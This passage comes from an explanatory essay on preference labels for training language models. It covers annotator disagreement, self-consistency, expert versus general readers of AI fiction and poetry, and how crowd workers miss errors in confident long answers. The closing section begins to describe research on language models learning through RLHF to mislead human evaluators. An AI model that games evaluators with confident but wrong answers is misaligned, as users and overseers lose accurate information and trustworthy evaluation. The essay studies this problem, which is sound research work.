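Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown in theory that giving each response a single score combines divided preferences by Borda count. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens in practice by training reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and evaluating them on about 500 new pairs. A well-calibrated model should give the higher-scoring response a high probability of winning when annotators agree and a probability near 50% when they are divided.

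On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave an average probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed and 80% on disputed pairs. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model's confidence still did not distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels separated the two slightly better, with 75% on agreed pairs and 72% on disputed ones.

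The size of the gap is a poor signal of whether annotators disagree. One test measured how often the gap made a randomly chosen pair that annotators disagreed on look more disputed than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing scores 0.5, and the standard models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2.

A reward model can do better if it predicts a range of scores for each response, as in the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their original version reached 0.55 and 0.57 but became much worse at picking the preferred response. Zhang and colleagues also trained on ties and on the difference between slight and significant preferences, which raised the MultiPref score to 0.62 with no loss of accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 did best, at 0.65. Even with these improvements, a detector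 at this level will still misjudge many pairs.

On MultiPref, a language model judge chose a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%), although it could have called a tie. In disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In disputed pairs where both responses refused, it usually chose a refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help.

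The judge also scored answers to unclear prompts, giving an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant. Both approaches are sensible, but a model that asks questions would lose points in such a test, even though many users might prefer to be asked.

### Changing the question

If annotators disagree partly because the task is vague, asking a different question might reduce disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested two formats by having students compare pairs of responses and, at a different time, rate each response on its own from 1 to 5. Each student judged the same items in both formats, with the order changed between them, and two students judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

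The students' agreement was about the same for direct comparisons (a kappa of 0.40) as for preferences derived from the ratings (0.38), although researchers often assume that comparisons give more reliable labels. But only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous".

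Two annotators per item are too few to support that conclusion firmly. If a pair of responses divides readers exactly in half, two of those readers will still agree half the time by chance, and the pair will then look clear. So even if exactly the same items divided readers in both formats, an overlap of about half would be unsurprising. If the formats had nothing in common, the overlap would be about 11%. The observed 25% suggests that the format matters a good deal but some items are hard under both.

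Another approach is to supply context the prompt left out. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks, "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants may suit most people but would be a bad one for someone with high blood pressure. An annotator who knows nothing about the user has to guess what matters.

The team had language models write follow-up questions and possible answers for 1,881 such prompts. For the coffee question, this context might be that the user has hypertension. Three people then judged each pair of responses under one of three conditions. In the first, neither the judges nor the models that wrote the responses received the context. In the second, only the judges did, and in the third, both did. The human part of the study covered 100 prompts for each of three pairs of models.

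The team measured agreement as the average share of judges who chose the most common verdict. With ties included, the results were as follows:

| Models compared | No context | Judges see context | Judges and models see context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 67.8% | 72.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 74.0% | 75.5% | 75.8% |

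Agreement rose in every case, but the only statistically significant increase was for Claude and Llama in the last column. The middle column, where no increase was significant, is the cleaner test of missing context because the judges saw responses written under the same conditions as before.

The measure also makes agreement look higher than it is. Three people who flip coins to choose between two responses will score 75% on average, because at least two of them always match. Three who choose at random among A, B and a tie will average 63%. The human judges were therefore not far above chance, even with context. Many of the pairs must have been close, because the team picked models of similar rank, so a score near chance doesn't mean that the judges chose at random.

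Context had clearer effects on other outcomes. Judges who saw it gave fewer reasons based on style, tone or length and more based on content. By majority vote, judges preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context, but preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33% when both they and the models had it. A team could therefore get stable agreement from vague prompts and still learn little about which model serves users better when given their circumstances.

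For the goldfish poems, the missing context might be that the reader is four years old. If the parent and the poetry editor both knew this, they could agree on the couplets without changing their tastes. Some annotators disagree because each has imagined a different user.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

Two annotators may disagree because they have different lasting tastes, or because neither would give the same answer twice. Keeping both labels makes sense in the first case, but in the second, a developer who models each person's taste will mostly be modelling noise. Developers can distinguish the two cases by asking the same person again, but not by measuring agreement between people.

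Dsouza and Kovatchev had each student judge the same pairs twice, in different formats. A student's direct comparison matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, while direct comparisons by two different students matched 59% of the time. Outright reversals occurred 12% of the time within a student and 19% between students, and kappa was 0.50 within a student and 0.40 between students. These figures show some lasting personal taste, but not much. The change of format probably accounts for part of the inconsistency within a student, so asking the same question twice would be a fairer test.

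*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. Its participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply drew on personal details about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers:

| First answer | Preferred the same reply three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
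| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging replies written for them, so they should have known which they preferred, yet they failed to repeat about a third of their choices. Some of those changes would have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply. The 15-point gap between the two kinds of answer is plausible, but with samples this small it could easily be chance. The team took the gap seriously enough to train and test its reward model only on "much better" choices. Developers who reduce every answer to a single bit, as Lambert describes, give both kinds the same weight.

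### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should check whether a label reflects a preference at all before they decide how to combine it with others. They draw on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many survey respondents with no settled opinion on a policy question answered it anyway, and that their answers to the same question months apart had almost no correlation.

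Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale and sometimes scored the same reply more than once:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
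- A constructed preference is one that a person makes up on the spot from whatever stands out. Someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. It could seem balanced or evasive.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a lapse in attention. One chatbot merely repeated the user's question, and the same person scored this at 47 and at 1.
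- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, and it should survive a change of day or wording.

Each type calls for a different response. A developer can discard non-attitudes, word questions more carefully to reduce constructed preferences, and repair the task or screen annotators to remove artifacts. Only genuine preferences justify the methods for representing many points of view.

To help tell the types of disagreement apart, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or check whether an annotator takes a coherent position across related items. But if one annotator consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" and another consistently reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass all four tests, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

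The evidence from PRISM is weaker than the examples suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where the same person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidates, or 19.9%. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response, and different responses to one prompt may well deserve different scores. An appendix gives 54.9% for a much larger pool of candidates at nominally the same similarity threshold, so it is unclear how common such inconsistency is.

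The team classified only the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from how they defined the category. The 44 cases also provide no evidence about people who gave consistent scores.

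### What the 18.6% figure measures

The other tests use a different dataset, *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings in this dataset. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and for these, 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points.

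Both versions in one such pair asked how to make a nuclear reactor more powerful while disabling its safety systems. One annotator scored the first version 100 and the second 0, but the average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65. The first version mentioned overriding controls and ignoring alarms, while the second asked for a plan to maximise power output. People may have seen a difference in intent that the researchers considered only a difference in wording. With only three pairs, one debatable case changes the result considerably.

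The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't depend on the seven pairs. The team grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts the same person rated}}.$$

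They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. They compared draws from all annotators with draws from the more consistent half.

The paper does not explain how it arrived at its published figure of 18.6%. An appendix reports that the label flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the team used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Adding the two gives 18.7%, which is close to the published figure.

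The measure is also doubtful. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from innocent to dangerous. A careful person might rate them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while someone who objects to the whole subject rates all five at 90. The formula can count the careful person as less consistent. It may therefore favour strict raters, which might explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret that gap as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency.

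Even a corrected figure would apply to harm ratings of borderline prompts, where changing a few voters can easily flip the majority. Nobody has shown that removing inconsistent annotators would change as many choices between two poems. Nor has anyone shown that it would improve the reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge is an open question.

Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the disputed figure, is to repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, though this is too few to judge individuals with much confidence. Someone who makes the same choice again 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 items. Pooling the repeats across annotators would give a much firmer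 estimate of how often people make the same choice again, and a developer could calculate it separately for poems, factual answers and refusals.

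## Poetry and fiction: where trained readers and general readers part

Asking people the same question twice shows whether their preferences are stable, but two groups can have equally stable preferences that conflict. If a poetry editor and a parent keep choosing different goldfish poems, a developer would want to know whether the editor notices something the parent misses or just likes a different kind of poem. The low ratings English teachers gave GPT-2's stories don't show which is true, because those stories were often plainly incoherent.

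Fluent text is a harder test. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained and general readers to judge the same pairs of literary excerpts.

### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

The team recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes. Nearly all had an MFA (a master's degree in fine arts) or were studying for one. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the scene to write. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

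The team paired each of the 150 human excerpts with an AI excerpt for the same author. Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair, without knowing who or what had written it. No writer judged their own work. The 516 general readers in the whole study were college graduates from Prolific. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In another, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

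The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They paired each copy's excerpt with each of the three human excerpts for that author. Three trained readers and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 pairs, bringing the total to 10,920 judgments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour the AI. On quality, the prompted models scored 0.13 with trained readers and 1.82 with general readers. These figures make the preferences look larger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and since readers had to choose one or the other, this squares the ordinary odds. If *p* is the chance of choosing the AI excerpt,

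$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. They favoured the human writers by a little under three to one, although the paper describes a six- to eightfold preference. The same formula reproduces the win rates the team published for the fine-tuned models.

| | Trained readers chose AI | General readers chose AI | Kappa, trained | Kappa, general |
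|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style, prompted models | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

(Odds ratios are in brackets. The percentages for prompted models follow from them.)

The two groups gave opposite verdicts on quality when the models were prompted. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, though trained readers preferred it only narrowly on quality, with a confidence interval of about 52% to 64%. The fine-tuned results come from only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, and GPT-4o corrected their grammar and awkward phrasing before anyone judged them. All the models date from 2024, so the results for prompted text may not hold for current ones.

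*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) evidently reuses the trained readers' judgments from the first paper, so it is not a replication. The number of writers, the 50 authors, the 150 and 90 pairs, the experts' kappas and the ethics approval number all match. It reports that 28 expert judges preferred human writing to prompted AI text but preferred AI text after fine-tuning, while 131 lay judges leaned towards the AI in both cases. Those lay judges may be among the first paper's 516. The second paper is useful mainly for the reasons that readers gave and for interviews with 21 of the writers.

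### Perception or schooling

The trained readers were probably detecting something in the text. They agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, and far more than the English teachers had about which stories were enjoyable. Among prompted excerpts, they were also less likely to choose those with higher scores from Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. General readers' choices were much less related to these scores. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained readers' objection to the AI text also disappeared after fine-tuning.

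Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices. To count clichés, Chakrabarty and colleagues had a language model list the possible ones in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then checked the list separately, and the team counted only phrases that both accepted. Three measured features together accounted for 25.4% of the link. So the researchers could name some of what the trained readers disliked, but about three quarters of the link remains unexplained.

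The trained readers also had a lot in common apart from skill. They came from a small number of US programmes, and those described in the second paper were all aged 25 to 35. When they chose a human excerpt, they were choosing work by someone with much the same education. This design makes it hard to separate perception from schooling, because either would make the trained readers agree.

The trained readers also had more information. Those who had written imitations for the study knew what the exercise was, whereas general readers judging quality saw two excerpts with no explanation. One general reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace was famous for long sentences, so a reader who knew he was being imitated could count them as a success.

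The wording of the question may also explain some of the gap. The on-screen instructions were to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers mostly cited whether a text flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow, which is close to those criteria. Trained readers wrote more about voice, imagery and what a character's thoughts revealed. General readers may therefore have answered the question as written, while trained readers answered a broader one. Neither group said which excerpt they would rather read.

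A trained reader and a general reader compared two excerpts, one of which followed a character called Kant in a chatty voice full of internet slang. Both noticed the voice but drew opposite conclusions about it. The trained reader praised the "idiosyncratic narrative voice" and thought the slang made Kant believable. The general reader found the conversational style hard to follow, had to reread the excerpt and preferred the plainer one. Teaching the general reader to spot a narrative voice might not have changed that choice.

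After fine-tuning, both groups chose the AI's text more often, which doesn't fit a pure clash of tastes. If general readers liked what trained readers disliked, their preference for the AI should have fallen, but it rose from 57% to 70%. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second covers one model and 30 authors. But when the team compared each author's results before and after fine-tuning, with all readers combined, the AI's share of the quality votes also rose for 24 of the 30 authors.

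The most plausible explanation is that trained readers reliably notice clichés that many general readers either miss or don't mind. A direct test would be to point out the clichés to general readers and see whether they change their choices. Those who did would have been missing something, but it would be hard to call the choice a mistake for those who still preferred the text.

The interviews suggest that training doesn't always produce a consistent standard. After learning that some of their preferred excerpts came from a model, one writer said they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had passed over more unusual work. This is weak evidence because the researchers had sent each writer only cases where the AI had won.

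### A consistent lean among readers who rarely agree

The general readers chose the prompted AI excerpt 57% of the time, with a confidence interval of about 55% to 59%. Their kappa was only 0.08, but that doesn't mean they chose at random, because an average can be precise even when readers often disagree. Careless readers would have moved the figure towards 50%.

The team also tried to screen out careless readers. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the team excluded people who used AI to write their explanations or who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison. That minimum was lenient, since a pair could run to 900 words.

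The general readers' lean toward the AI excerpts doesn't show that every one of them had a preference. If 85% of them had flipped coins and the other 15% had always chosen the AI excerpt, the average would also have been about 57%. A reward model trained on these labels would learn the lean in either case.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which over 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. The quiz takers were self-selected, but they are a separate and much larger group, and they leaned in the same direction.

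### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) had already made headlines with a similar finding. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes the materials as five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and five ChatGPT imitations of each poet. Porter and Machery used the first five poems that ChatGPT produced, whatever their quality. One of the "Chaucer" imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

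In the first experiment, 1,634 people guessed which poems were human and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Scimex, a science news service, reports that people who knew nothing about the source tended to prefer the AI poems. People who were told that a poem was human rated it higher, whether or not this was true. Annotators' beliefs about the source can change their labels, which is a good reason to hide the source from them.

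Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well partly because they were easier to understand. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained that a poem didn't make sense more often about the human poems than the AI ones. Many apparently took difficulty as a sign that a machine had written the poem, which would explain why their guesses were worse than chance.

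The poems were easy to tell apart. Davis found that nearly all of ChatGPT's had a regular metre and that most came in four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. A rule that attributes every sonnet, couplet and simply rhymed set of four-line stanzas to ChatGPT is right about 88% of the time. Participants could see the rhymes too, but they didn't know that simple rhymes were a sign of ChatGPT's work.

Davis calls the AI poems staggeringly banal and thinks it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman is better than the imitation, but accepts that preferring the cheerful, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable". On this account, which poem a reader prefers and which poem is better are different questions, so a developer who collects only preference labels shouldn't treat them as judgements of literary quality.

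The choice of poets probably put the human poems at a disadvantage. Davis suggests that readers might have liked Tennyson, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more than the chosen poets, who mostly didn't write for a mass audience. Lit Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* adds that seven of the ten were born in the 19th century or earlier, so their language was also unfamiliar. The AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old.

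The study also provides little evidence about trained readers. Over 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Those who reported more experience did no better at spotting the AI poems, but a sample like this would contain few people with an editor's training.

Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog who has an MFA in experimental poetics, found a quiz based on the study very easy. But she describes the poetry that wins acclaim as often esoteric and "not necessarily all that pleasant to read", and says she lost interest in it partly because it had become so obscure. A chatbot trained entirely on expert judgments could lose most of its readers for the same reason. She also points out that the people whose preferences train language models are not usually selected for expertise, so the models may have learned simple rhymes partly from them. This is a guess, and she suggests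 the training text as another possible cause.

### Reader profiles across five datasets

Other comparisons of human and AI writing have produced conflicting results. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that this is largely because the readers in each study valued different things. They collected five public datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers.

The researchers measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and swings in emotion. They converted each reader's ratings into pairs in which the reader liked one story more than the other. They then trained a separate model for each reader to predict the preferred story from the differences in features. Each model gave a profile of which features mattered most to that reader, and the researchers sorted these profiles into two groups without using information about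 expertise.

One group was mainly general readers, and the features that best predicted their choices included sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability. The other was mainly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on range of topics, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and changes in emotion. Both groups included literature students.

The share of comparisons won by AI text differed enormously between datasets:

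| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23% |
| Editors, scholars and instructors | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Writing professors, agents and authors | Authors of *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

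The more expert readers also saw better human writing, so the table can't show how much of the fall is due to their expertise. A business student might well prefer a *New Yorker* story to one by GPT-3.5.

The two profiles have a similar weakness, which is that each dataset had its own readers, so an apparent difference between readers could be a difference between the stories or rating forms. A feature that barely varies within a set of stories can't predict anyone's choices among them, even if readers care about it a lot. The literature students are better evidence of real differences, because people within one dataset ended up in different groups. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both kinds of reader the same pairs, and their results support Marco and colleagues' main point that the verdict depends on who is reading.

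### Phrases that win over experts and crowds

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that each group rewards in single phrases. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of fiction by people and by language models, and marked whether each phrase made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed novel. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its word sequences are common. A line by GPT-5 about a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" was highly unusual but did not fit its context.

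Saakyan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 some of these examples and had it count the novel and out-of-place phrases in other texts. They checked whether the counts predicted people's choices in two sets of 450 comparisons. In one, three experts per pair compared imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by models. The other came from LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. An odds ratio above 1 means that text with more of these phrases was more likely to win:

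| GPT-5 found more | Expert choices | Crowd choices |
|---|---|---|
| Novel phrases | 1.88 (p = 0.014) | 1.24 (p = 0.054) |
| Out-of-place phrases | 0.95 (p = 0.832) | 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Experts favoured passages with more novel phrases. The crowd may have favoured them too, but less strongly, and it also marked down phrases that GPT-5 classified as out of place. This is consistent with the preference of the general readers who wanted text that was easy to follow.

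The contrast is only suggestive, because the two groups judged different texts. Experts compared a person's writing with a model's, while the crowd compared writing from two models. The gap between the two novelty effects is also small enough to be chance. GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that professional writers considered out of place. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the writers' marks, it scored 14 for those phrases and 41 for novel ones. Some of the phrases it flagged may have been deliberate oddities that experts enjoyed, in which case the crowd's dislike of them would reflect agreement with GPT-5 about style. The expert comparisons may also be the ones Chakrabarty and colleagues used, since the design and the numbers match, so they shouldn't count as independent support.

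Two professional writers rarely marked the same phrase as novel. The writers called a phrase novel in 7% of 8,618 judgments, or about 600 times, and those marks fell on 589 different phrases, although at least three writers read each passage. The published agreement score of 0.78 looks high because its formula treats yes and no as equally likely by chance, and the writers said no 93% of the time. Trained readers can apparently agree on which of two excerpts is better without agreeing on which phrases are original. They may be responding to an overall impression, or to faults such as clichés more than to particular strengths.

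### Whose judgment the label should represent

Anyone buying preference labels for creative writing has to choose between trained readers and lay judges, because the two groups produce different labels. By majority vote, trained readers favoured the human excerpt in 124 of the 150 prompted pairs, while lay judges did so in 66. At least 58 pairs would therefore get opposite labels depending on which group judged them.

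More votes from general readers would not bring their labels closer to the trained readers'. By the Spearman–Brown formula, with kappa again used as an estimate of the reliability of one vote, about 24 general readers would rank the prompted pairs as consistently as three trained readers, but their ranking would be different. Using general readers might not save money either. Three trained readers cost $22.50 per pair, and at the study's rate of $15 an hour, 24 general readers would cost less only if each took under four minutes to read both excerpts and explain the choice.

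When votes from trained and general readers are pooled, the result depends on how many readers each group has. The study had three trained and 19 general readers per pair, and about 53% of all quality votes went to the prompted AI, so a simple majority would have gone against the trained readers' preference. A buyer who wants both judgments needs to record which group each annotator belongs to, and should probably ask annotators separately which text is better written and which they would rather read.

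The right group of raters depends on the product. A company that makes an app for bedtime verse has good reason to ask parents, even if a poetry editor would dislike the rhymes. A publisher that wants help with literary fiction should ask editors, and accept that many general readers would have chosen differently. The choice is less clear for a general chatbot, because the same model has to serve both groups, and a label that records only which text is "better" doesn't show which group's preference it reflects.

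## Long answers: what annotators miss when they cannot check the content

One of the two goldfish poems plays on the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Goldfish can remember things for months, but the mistake doesn't make the poem worse. In a long answer about training a goldfish, the same claim would be an error, and an annotator who believed the myth would miss it.

Two people can prefer different poems without either being wrong, but a factual claim is true or false whatever annotators think of it. Annotators often lack the knowledge and time to check a page of such claims. They can immediately see an answer's length, neatness, confidence and fluency, so they tend to judge correctness by these features instead.

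Extra votes amplify a mistake that most annotators share. If 70% of annotators choose whichever answer sounds more confident, a majority of five will pick that answer 84% of the time, even when it is wrong. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to score confident answers above accurate ones.

### Fluency, length, formatting and confidence

In 2021, fluency was still a useful clue to the quality of a long answer. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that looked up Wikipedia passages and wrote paragraph-long answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". When asked why almost all boats are white, it began sensibly with the cost of paint, but then added that "many boats have an airbreathing function".

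About twenty volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, compared long answers in pairs. They preferred human answers to a system's by 68% to 14% for one version of the system and 72% to 17% for another. In interviews, they said both answers were often fluent but one eventually went off topic, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

The volunteers found correctness much harder to judge. They said they often didn't know the topics and found paragraph-long answers demanding, especially when only part of an answer was right. They took about two minutes per pair. They could use Wikipedia, but thought experts would be better judges of the facts. Krishna and colleagues did not measure how often the volunteers were wrong, so this evidence is self-reported.

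Fluency no longer separates good answers from bad ones. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found grammar or spelling mistakes in under 1% of the responses they collected, too few to study further.

In the same study, crowd workers gave longer responses higher scores, but only up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. A longer answer may well be better because it covers more, so preferring length isn't always a mistake, but it is when the extra text is wrong. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Kabir and others on programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and others attribute this preference to a wordy, chatty style.

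**Formatting** is also partly a matter of real quality, since broken pages make a report worse. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals compare finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Its own GPT-5 failed to follow instructions least often and was among the most accurate models, but it lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude Opus 4.1, which stood out for its layouts, did better overall.

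The team then prompted GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including how each page looked. The black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also told the model to check for correctness.

**Confidence** has the clearest evidence against it. Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions about style, then had them write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to sound cautious and unsure. Crowd workers marked the errors they saw in each response, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer, the share marked as containing a factual error was:

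| Style instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where crowd workers reported the fewest. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught at most roughly 9% of the errors in assertive text and 57% of those in cautious text. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their figures are imprecise, and they knew what they were testing. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap in assertive text between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%.

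The workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look anything up while checking both responses for seven kinds of error.

An agreement score would not have revealed the missed errors, because two workers who both miss an error still agree. In an earlier experiment with the same kinds of question, the workers' agreement on factual errors, corrected for chance, was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same responses, and a factual error lowered these ratings much less than a refusal to answer did.

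### The reasons experts give

Experts should be better at checking the content of long answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested how experts choose between answers. They hired people with degrees in seven fields, from biology to law, to compare answers to questions in their own field. Some pairs contained an answer by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and a popular human answer from Reddit. Others contained two human answers. The experts made 260 judgments, explained each one in writing, and spent 15 to 30 minutes per question.

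Experts preferred the GPT-3 answer 61.8% of the time on average across the fields. They chose it 90% of the time in economics and law, but only 24.4% of the time in history. The human-written answers in history were the longest in the study, at 356 words on average, and exceeded the model's answers in length by the widest margin. The experts may have been rewarding fuller explanations or length itself, and the win rates don't show which.

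The team compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 by crowd workers who annotated for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and crowd workers in 20. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowd workers. Crowd workers based their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details more often than experts did. Both groups most often chose based on how easy the answer was to follow.

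Part of this contrast may be an artefact. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, so they had more room to mention everything, and the two groups judged different questions. But longer explanations can't account for the crowd workers' greater interest in conciseness and detail. The result fits the idea that people judge answers on the qualities they are able to assess. One expert objected that an answer about blood clots said blood thinners break clots down, which they can't do. A person without medical knowledge would have had no reason to question that claim.

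Experts can also rely on stand-ins for quality. One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it gave two causes, hormonal and environmental, while the other answer gave one. The expert also noted that both answers missed genetics, a major cause. Counting causes is a quick way to judge completeness, but a model can do well on that count by listing more causes.

Agreement among the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the different weight that experts gave to accuracy, completeness and other qualities, rather than to poor judgment. Two economists can agree that an answer is accurate but incomplete and still disagree about whether it is better than a fuller answer with a small mistake.

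### Training on approval

If annotators accept some kinds of wrong answers, training may push a model towards giving them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by having people judge a model's answers before and after training.

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

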